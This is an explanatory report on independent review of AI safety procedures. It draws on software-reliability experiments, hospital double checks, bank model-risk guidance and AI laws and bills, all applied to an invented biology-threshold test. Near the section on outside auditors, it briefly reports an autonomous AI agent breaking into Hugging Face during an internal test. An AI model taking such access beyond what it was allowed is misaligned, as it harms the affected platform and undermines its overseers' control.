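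The Research Triangle Institute had used Knight and Leveson's missile-defence problem in an earlier experiment, which exposed unexpected ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them. Their students still emailed a few questions, and whenever a question revealed a general flaw, the answer went to everyone.

Knight and Leveson later examined the faults that several programs shared and thought that none came from an unclear specification. This suggests that earlier users had improved the specification, although Knight and Leveson were judging their own text.

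A newcomer asks about things that everybody on the team already knows, and answering takes up experts' time. But people go on holiday and change jobs, and the person following an incident procedure at three in the morning may be the newest member of staff. An easy way to find gaps in the procedure is to have a newcomer carry it out from the text alone and write down every point where they had to guess.

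A reviewer who is new to a procedure is better at finding missing steps than mistaken judgments. Someone who knows no biology may well ask what to do if the score is 69%, but probably won't be able to tell whether the questions measure dangerous ability. A newcomer's fresh view also doesn't last, because once the author has explained what "the final model" means, the reviewer will read it that way too.

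### How much a second reader adds

Suppose a procedure has 100 faults, and the author and the reviewer can each find 60 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer finds 60% of the 40 faults that the author missed, which is 24. The share that they find together is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84,

or 84%. Now suppose that 20 of the faults are invisible to both, perhaps because they learned the same wrong idea of what makes a biology test realistic. If each finds 75% of the other 80 faults, each still finds 60 in total. But together they find only

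0.8 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.75,

or 75%. The reviewer now adds 15 faults to the author's 60, and 25 remain. A third reader of the same kind would raise the total to about 79%, and no number of such readers could get past 80%. The developer would do better to look for someone with different training.

Comparing the two readers' lists would not reveal the problem. A common way to estimate the total number of faults is to multiply the two readers' counts and divide by the number of faults that both found. If their misses are unrelated, 36 faults appear on both lists, and the estimate is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is correct. If they share the blind spot, 45 faults appear on both lists, and the estimate is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. The readers have found 75 faults between them, so the company would think that only five remained.

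Knight and Leveson mainly wanted to measure this kind of overlap in real programs. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs side by side and taking the majority answer, assuming the programs would fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random tests. Six never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as the 126 or so expected if their failures had been unrelated. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

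Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others. A reviewer from another organisation, or one with a longer career, may therefore help less than a developer hopes. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software on which lives depend, no experiment could justify assuming that separate programs fail independently.

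The same data also give some reason for optimism. The average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on only about 13. This overlap was serious, since unrelated failures would have coincided on fewer than one test on average. But when one program was wrong, a second would still have given the right answer in the great majority of cases. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method's reliability might be lower than the theory predicted, not that the method was useless.

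AI developers could use the method on individual decisions. A second biologist could set a passing score without seeing the author's 70%. If the biologist arrived at 50%, the two would have to explain the difference. Cost used to be a major obstacle to writing a whole program several times, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a software engineering blog post, reports that people have begun to experiment with doing so now that language models make programs cheap to write. A model could also draft alternative procedures, although similar models may well make similar mistakes.

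### Second checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. For 3,296 of these, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that might influence the second. Only 36, or 1%, got an independent check.

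Where the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without. But the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so there may have been no effect. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which checking was optional, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Perhaps people pay more attention to a check they have decided is worth doing. The researchers did not assign the checks at random, though, and the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful anyway.

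*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2019 review by Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, found too little evidence to conclude that a second check helps. Only three of its 13 studies were of good quality. One of those linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied that this should not stop hospitals from using independent double checks judiciously. That seems right, because only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

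Even if a second check works, it may take a lot of time. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications when two people checked and 2.98 when one did, or about one error avoided for every 1,160 medications. Westbrook and colleagues found that a check took 6.4 minutes on average, so avoiding one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This is a rough estimate because the error rates and the checking time come from different hospitals. That much checking would be worthwhile for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but probably not for a vitamin tablet.

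Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague made it harder for nurses to double-check. Staff at an AI company might behave similarly when a launch is close. If a reviewer receives the biology results with a note that reads "66%, below the threshold, please confirm by five o'clock", the note primes the reviewer to agree. The developer could instead give the reviewer the raw answers and ask what the procedure requires.

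### The case against a separate reviewer

Outsiders usually understand less than the author. An FAA-commissioned panel found after the crashes that the agency had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited experience. These staff might have missed the problem with MCAS even if Boeing had shown them everything. Some years earlier, the inspector general had found that the FAA's oversight of companies like Boeing often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

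A reviewer at an AI company who didn't work on the biology test could easily spend three weeks learning how it works and then find only formatting problems. The author can help by explaining the test, but that takes time and can pass on the author's assumptions. If the only available reviewer knows no biology, it may be better to give the author another week to work on the test.

Reviews also delay urgent fixes. Suppose someone posts a method on a Friday night for getting round a model's safeguards, and the engineer on duty wants to change a filter. Waiting for a review on Monday would leave the model exposed all weekend. An author who knows that every edit leads to a two-week review may also leave a known defect alone until there are enough changes to make the review worthwhile.

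A company can partly address this by letting urgent changes take effect at once and cancelling them if nobody reviews them within, say, five days. Changes that weaken a safeguard could wait for approval, but they are not always easy to identify, because a filter that blocks the new attack may let an old one through.

A second signature may also make the first signer careless. Zhao and colleagues warn that double-checking can shift responsibility between the two nurses and reduce each one's attention. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague. The effect does not have to be extreme to cancel the benefit. In the example with 20 invisible faults, the author and the reviewer each found 75% of the other 80. If each relied on the other and found only half of them, together they would find

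0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60,

which is what a careful author would have found alone. The company would have paid for two people and got the work of one. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is at AI companies. A developer could reduce it by having the author record the results of her own check before the reviewer starts, so that both can see later who missed what.

Finally, approval can create false confidence. According to the inspector general, the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Airlines and passengers had no way of knowing that the FAA had certified the plane without that understanding.

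At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI raised a similar concern about using models to generate cases for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She cautioned that this could create a false sense of security if people do not consider the depth, breadth and timing of the testing. Managers at the invented developer who see that a reviewer has approved the 200-question test may keep using it for much more capable models. The reviewer could reduce this risk by writing down which models the approval covers and which parts of the procedure nobody examined.

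These drawbacks are another reason to reserve separate reviewers for choices that may stay in place for years and aren't urgent, such as the 70% threshold.

### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

The nurses were verifying doses against prescriptions, so each check had a right answer. An AI safety reviewer who checks whether staff asked all 200 questions is doing similar work, and the finding that primed checks add little probably applies. It is less clear what the hospital studies imply for a reviewer who spends a month thinking about whether 70% is the right threshold, because that reviewer has far more time but no known right answer to compare the threshold with.

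Knight and Leveson's programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. The researchers warned that their result might not extend to other programs. They also compared people who wrote the same thing separately, whereas a reviewer reads what the author has already written. This could increase the overlap in errors, because the reviewer may be led to see the problem the way the author did.

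They could count failures only because they had another, heavily tested program to compare the results with. No AI developer has a procedure it knows to be correct. Outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's reasoning, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's, but nobody can count the faults that both sides missed. The 84% and 75% in the calculation therefore illustrate how overlap works and do not predict what a review at an AI company would find.

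The result from Gujarat seems to apply more directly, because developers that choose and pay their own auditors have the same conflict of interest as the factories did. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given the record of this practice in other industries. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

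The Gujarat reforms would be harder to copy in full. Engineers there could remeasure a chimney's emissions with the same instruments. An AI company could have someone rerun a fifth of its tests, but no instrument can remeasure a judgment about how much help to a novice is too much. Random assignment also works best when there are many qualified auditors. With only a few, a lottery could easily send a cybersecurity specialist to review a biology test.

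The 737 MAX is a single case that investigators studied because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often company employees who act for a regulator do the job well. But it shows that a reviewer can find the right defect and still fail to prevent the accident, which could also happen outside aviation.

AI companies also change their products much faster than aircraft makers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and the software around them. If a review of the biology test takes six weeks and the developer releases a new model every two months, the approval will be useful for about two weeks unless it also covers the next model. A review of the reasons for the 70% threshold could stay useful longer if the reviewer records which changes would make it outdated.

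## Rules that ask for a separate reviewer inside the organisation

Some organisations have no choice about having a separate reviewer, because a supervisor expects them to have one. This practice is most developed in banking. Banks use formulas to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will fail to repay, and they can lose a great deal of money if a formula is bad. Supervisors call such a formula a "model" and publish guidance on who should check it. The guidance fits the work of AI developers fairly well, although it does not apply to them. The invented test of 200 biology questions, for example, also turns raw data into an estimate that managers use to make a decision.

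### The 2011 guidance for American banks

For fifteen years, American banks worked under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, which means critical analysis by informed and objective people who can find a model's weaknesses and get the bank to fix them.

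Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they work separately from the developers and when their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. They need enough technical knowledge to argue with the people who built the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the support of senior management. The supervisors suggested looking for evidence of this influence in actual cases where a review led the bank to change a model or how it used one. An AI company could similarly count the thresholds it has changed and the releases it has delayed after a reviewer objected.

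Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model generally should not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party critically reviewed their work and did further checks. Bank supervisors use "validation" to include checking that the data and code are correct, which engineers would call verification, as well as checking whether the design makes sense and whether the estimates match what later happens.

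Users of a model do question it, but they are not independent critics. The supervisors warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. In the invented case, the product team would want a second look at a score of 71% but would probably accept 66%. If a model's true score is exactly 70%, it avoids the extra safeguards about 47% of the time with a single test. If the product team can ask for one retest with new questions, and a retest happens only when the first score reaches 70%, the chance rises to about 71%, even though nobody has cheated on either test.

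The supervisors also wanted banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material change. If a review found significant defects, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the old guidance. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text is attached to the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

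The guidance still includes effective challenge, in slightly different words. Reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made.

The agencies dropped the general rule against validators who are responsible for the model and wrote that the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". Sound practice still includes defining who does what and dealing with conflicts of interest, such as the different incentives of development and validation groups. This implies a separate reviewer, but a bank could argue that someone on the development team was objective enough to validate a low-risk model.

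The yearly review no longer applies either, and timing now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, but if the need is urgent it can start earlier, provided it tells the people concerned about the limitations and adds suitable controls, such as closer monitoring.

Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance. They can still act against violations of the law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing models badly. The formal change is small because SR 11-7 was never a law, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated it as one.

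The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely on many complex models. A similar figure for AI developers would have to measure something other than assets, because a company with few assets could still release a dangerous model.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies explained that both are new and changing rapidly. The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

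### Arguments over the looser guidance

The agencies have a good point about structure, because a validation department can have its own manager and budget and still produce paperwork that changes nothing. The hospital double checks also showed that adding a second person does not guarantee an independent check. SR 11-7 described independence as "not an end in itself" and said to judge it by actions and outcomes, so the new statement departs from it less than it appears to.

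The old guidance also took up a lot of time at small banks, which have few specialists. Revalidating simple formulas left those specialists less time for risky ones. The OCC (2025) had already announced that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. It also promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated, if the bank's choice was reasonable. The announcement was probably needed because not everyone had read the guidance that way. Davis Polk reports that many people found the 2011 text too prescriptive but also unclear in key places.

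Relying on rigour is a problem because rigour is much harder to check than structure. An examiner can tell from an organisation chart whether the validator reports to the developer, but needs the skill and time to repeat part of the review to judge its quality. A bank that wants a lenient review can now defend one more easily, and the examiner cannot object that it departs from the guidance.

Others worry about who will do the checking if supervisors do less. A few weeks before the change, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers had warned that the United States was replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence. Under SR 26-2, a bank's internal auditors generally judge whether its practices are rigorous, but those auditors work for the bank. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies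 to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Her argument was about supervision and cyber threats in general, so it applies only indirectly to the model guidance.

It is too early to know who is right. A bad credit formula may do no visible harm until the next recession, which is why SR 11-7 recommended validation in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. An AI developer could both follow the 2026 approach of putting the most effort into its riskiest procedures and keep the 2011 rule that people responsible for a procedure do not validate it. Keeping that rule adds little work if the company has to review the procedure anyway.

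### Generative AI at banks

The footnote in SR 26-2 left banks to rely on their own risk management for the systems that most resemble a frontier developer's products. American Banker published a complaint that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

In June, however, people familiar with the matter said supervisors were assessing banks' AI with existing tools, including model risk management, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. So the exclusion may have made less difference in practice than its wording suggests.

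On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", a term taken from an executive order. Under the framework, uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation", and what could go wrong matters more than technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

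According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework sets no new expectations for banks, and the degree of independence can vary with how the AI is used. Under the framework, a reviewer may need the authority to reject or halt an action, along with enough expertise, information and time, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour is unlikely to have all of these.

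The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. If that person also gave the AI its instructions, they were checking their own work, so the review was not independent.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also known as SS1/23, includes independent validation as one of its five principles. It took effect in May 2024. According to KPMG's (2023) summary, validation should provide "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge to model development and use". The person or committee that approves a model should also make sure that the bank acts on each of the validators' recommendations.

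British banks also need an independent review of "post-model adjustments", which are corrections that staff make to a model's output. Suppose someone at the invented developer decided that five of the AI model's right answers were lucky guesses and subtracted them from its score. Under a similar rule, someone independent would have to review that decision, even if it seemed sensible.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The quotation above is from the 2023 version, which the authority has since updated, according to its rulebook entry.

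*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all the financial institutions OSFI regulates, and its definition of a model includes AI. It gives separate roles to the people who develop, own, review and approve a model. The owner may also be the developer or a user, but the definition of a reviewer contains no such allowance. Institutions' policies should also maintain "appropriate independence and objectivity".

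Under the Canadian guideline, a reviewer may also advise developers on whether a model suits its purpose. This advice is useful, but a reviewer who proposes a threshold becomes one of its authors. The depth and frequency of review depend on the model's risk rating, which can reflect how autonomously the model works. The rating also determines the level of authority needed to approve the model, so a junior manager could not approve the riskiest ones.

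The Monetary Authority of Singapore has so far relied more on describing good practice. In a December 2024 information paper, it reported that banks generally used independent validation for the AI systems with the greatest potential impact and peer review for less important ones. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions, with controls in proportion to the risk.

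### Rules written for AI

The EU's voluntary code for AI developers divides responsibility for the most serious risks among several people. Under Measure 8.1 of its Safety & Security chapter, a board committee or similar body oversees the whole system, and other people have these tasks:

- **Risk ownership:** The executives who run research or product development also manage the risks that their work creates.
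- **Support and monitoring:** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company manages those risks and is responsible for risk assessments. This executive must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk.
- **Assurance:** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board, or a similar independent body, whether the company's processes are adequate.

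This arrangement is presumed to comply with the measure, but a company that signs the Code can divide the work differently if that suits its structure. Smaller companies have simpler options. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act and show how it does so.

Measure 1.3 of the Code concerns the safety framework. A developer must reassess its framework at least every twelve months once its model is on the market. It must do so earlier if it has good reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. The assessment covers both of these questions, so it combines validation with verification. But the measure does not specify who should do it, and the people who wrote the framework could assess it themselves. (The Code deals separately with evaluators from outside the company.)

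The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Measure 1.3 of the 2023 version calls for regular assessments by "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers for the system", by independent assessors, or by both.

Federal agencies have a stricter rule under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which serves as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must assess the impact of such a system before using it. The assessment includes an independent review by someone in the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system. The memorandum does not govern the companies that sell AI to agencies.

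Both American texts require reviewers to be separate from the people who built the AI system, but not from those who wrote the safety procedure. At a frontier developer, these are often different people. The woman who chose the 70% threshold may never have trained a model, so under the voluntary framework's wording she could count as a suitable internal expert and assess her own test. Banks mostly avoid this problem because the model itself is under review, so excluding its developers excludes the people whose work is being assessed. An AI company could avoid it by also excluding the people who wrote the procedure.

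California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the company. Developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how they approach "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This mainly concerns verification, that is, whether staff carry out the processes. Another clause covers how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but does not specify who should review them.

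SB 53 can still make a separate review compulsory, because a company that promises one in its published framework must then carry it out. A violation can cost the company up to $1 million, which also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Must someone other than the author check? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US banks, until April 2026) | Yes, outright, though developers could do part of the work | Guidance that examiners treated like law |
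| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Implied | No criticism for departing from it |
| OCC framework for generative AI | Only suggested, for uses with serious consequences | Help for examiners |
| SS1/23 (UK banks) | Yes, outright | Supervisors' expectation |
| E-23 (Canadian financial institutions) | At least implied | Supervisors' expectation from May 2027 |
| Singapore's 2024 paper | Described as good practice | None |
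| EU Code, Measure 8.1 | Separates departments; the assurance role implies a separate checker | Voluntary |
| EU Code, Measure 1.3 | No | Voluntary |
| US AI Risk Management Framework, Measure 1.3 | Outright for people who built the AI system, but not for the procedure's author | Voluntary |
| M-25-21 (US agencies) | Outright for people who developed the AI system, but not for the procedure's author | Binding on agencies |
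| SB 53 (California) | No, unless the company promises it | Law |

### The 200-question test under the bank and EU rules

If the invented developer treated its biology test as a bank would have treated a model under SR 11-7, neither the testing team nor the product team could lead the validation. A validator from another department would ask for the evidence behind the 70% threshold and compare the method used to set it with alternatives.

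The validator would then carry out a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see whether the result changes. The AI model gave 132 right answers, and the developer adds safeguards at 140. If the marking script had wrongly rejected eight of the other 68 answers (about 12%), the model would have reached the threshold. The validator would therefore probably reread all 68 by hand, which might take a day.

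SR 11-7 also called for comparing a model's estimates with real outcomes. A bank can do this by counting how many borrowers fail to repay. An AI developer can't wait for a biological attack, but it could test whether its model helps novices do better at harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. If a model that had scored 60% helped them do much better, the threshold would be too high.

A validator would also check how often managers had overruled the test. The supervisors regarded frequent overrides of a bank's model as a sign that the model needed revision. If the developer had added safeguards to three of its last five models even though those three scored below the 70% threshold, its managers evidently did not trust the threshold, and the written procedure should match what they actually do.

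Finally, the validator would report the missing rule for close results. This is probably a significant defect, so the developer should stop relying on the test or use it only under tight constraints until it adds a rule. For example, it could add the safeguards to every model in the meantime.

Most of these checks would still be good practice under SR 26-2, but one of the author's colleagues on the testing team might be able to do them. The better view is that the guidance's principles should apply to the test, because estimating a true score from a sample of questions depends on statistical theory. The developer could still argue that the test is not a "model", since the new definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Counting right answers and comparing the total with 140 looks a lot like both. A procedure that ignores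 sampling error therefore has a better claim to exemption than one that deals with it properly.

Under Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, the head of research would own the risk from the model, and a vice-president for safety would monitor it. The testing team would most naturally report to the vice-president, who is responsible for risk assessments. This would protect the team from a head of research who wanted a quick release. But the vice-president would then be monitoring a testing procedure written by their own staff. Although the vice-president has no product to sell, they are responsible for the procedure's success and so would not count as an independent reviewer of it.

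That leaves the head of internal audit, who has to tell the board whether the company's processes are adequate. An auditor who examined the biology test with a biologist's help might well question the threshold. But the measure covers the company's risk processes as a whole and does not require a check of every procedure. The auditor could examine ten of sixty procedures, find them sound and never look at the biology test.

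The developer could reduce this risk by giving the auditor a list of the choices that releases depend on, including the 70% threshold, and requiring someone other than the author to check each one. Measure 1.3 might also bring the threshold to the board's attention sooner. The test cannot reliably distinguish 66% from 70%, so a score of 66% is arguably a good reason to reassess the framework before the end of the year.

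## Rules and pledges that bring in outside auditors

If an internal auditor at the invented developer told the board that the 70% threshold was too high and lost the argument, nobody outside the company would know. Some lawmakers think this is reason enough to bring in outsiders. Senator Adam Schiff argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the past decade has shown what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves, citing social media and foreign interference online.

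AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers. She says that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. That is a good reason for more checking, but not necessarily for using outsiders, who will also find the models hard to understand. The Boeing case supports the lawmakers better, because a company's own reviewer found the defect and the regulator never heard about it from him.

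In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Two months later, after Anthropic and Meta had also reported incidents, the companies promised to hire outside auditors.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Earlier laws in California and New York mostly have developers assess their own risks and disclose the results, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The law firm Hunton (2026) describes it as the first US law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices.

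The requirement starts on 1 January 2028. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that first meets these conditions later has 90 days before the requirement applies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has an auditor check whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks and explain any important departure. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how the company sets its risk thresholds, but it doesn't require the thresholds to be good.

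So the audit is mainly verification. At the invented developer, the auditor would confirm that staff asked the 200 questions and applied the 70% rule. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out. The auditor could use this assessment to criticise the lack of a rule for close results, but could also leave that out and still sign an accurate report.

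The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so a general audit firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

The rule on fees still leaves auditors a financial reason to write mild reports, because the developer hires an auditor every year and can choose a different one. If the fee is $2 million, and the developer has a 90% chance of rehiring the auditor after a mild report but only a 50% chance after a harsh one, a harsh report costs the auditor an expected 0.4 × $2 million = $800,000 of next year's income, even though this year's fee doesn't depend on the result.

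The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why. Readers might learn that the auditor had doubts about a biology test without learning what those doubts were. The report must also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods, which would at least help outsiders judge how much to trust it.

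A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may worry the company more.

### California regulates the auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. AB 1405, for example, includes a 12-month rule on former employees. The laws matter when a company hires an auditor for another reason, such as a promise in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to be audited. The two states require similar frameworks, so a company may well use one auditor for both.

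*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Frontier companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The paper concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

If good auditors are scarce, it makes sense to set standards for them before requiring audits. A state that required audits first could get many poor ones from firms that had never tested a frontier model. But firms have less reason to train auditors if nobody has to hire them, so California may wait a long time for the profession to grow by itself.

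### The EU Code and its exceptions

Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code's Safety & Security chapter, a developer that signs the Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for the most serious risks, in addition to its own tests. Outside evaluators aren't required if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

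A developer that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. At the invented company, staff would have to treat a score of 66% more cautiously than if an outside laboratory had confirmed it, perhaps by lowering the score at which they add safeguards.

The exception for safer models could delay the discovery of a defect in the questions. If the 200 questions fail to measure practical ability, an old model and a much more dangerous new one might both score 66%. The developer could then conclude in good faith that the new model is as safe as the old one and skip the outside test that would have shown otherwise.

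Appendix 4.5, on the security of model weights, calls for independent outside reviews when the company's own expertise is not sufficient, so a developer with a large security department could argue that it needs none. The developer sends the results of outside evaluations and security reviews to the EU's AI Office with its report on the model, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

The evaluators under Appendix 3.5 test the model but need not review the developer's procedure, so they might never learn why the company chose 70%.

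### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. Congress has not passed any of them.

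The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contained a detailed plan for private auditors. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Much of the wording matches the Illinois text.

Companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI over the same period would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". Despite its name, this organisation would mostly do validation, because it would judge whether the company's framework and handling of risks were adequate.

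The bill's standard for adequacy is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether staff followed the steps, and two competent organisations could easily disagree. To approve the 70% threshold, the organisation would have to estimate how much good a slightly more capable model would do and decide how to weigh that against a small chance of a biological attack.

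The organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, as managerial independence under IEEE 1012 also requires. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the organisation a strong reason to look for defects, but also a reason to protect itself by reporting every conceivable one, and the developer might then overlook the few that are serious.

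Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored the original July bill with a Republican colleague, has since revised it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party audits. Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep more protective state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

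Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verification organisations, but it would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An outside organisation's finding could therefore delay a launch, whereas the Illinois law doesn't require a developer to postpone anything because of a bad audit.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before employees or customers could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on 19 November, and the three sponsors have since produced a discussion draft.

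Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately. A developer that releases a model every two months would release nine in that time. AP expects any of these efforts to struggle even after Democrats take over Congress in January, partly because President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

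### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checking. Each company sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints a board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

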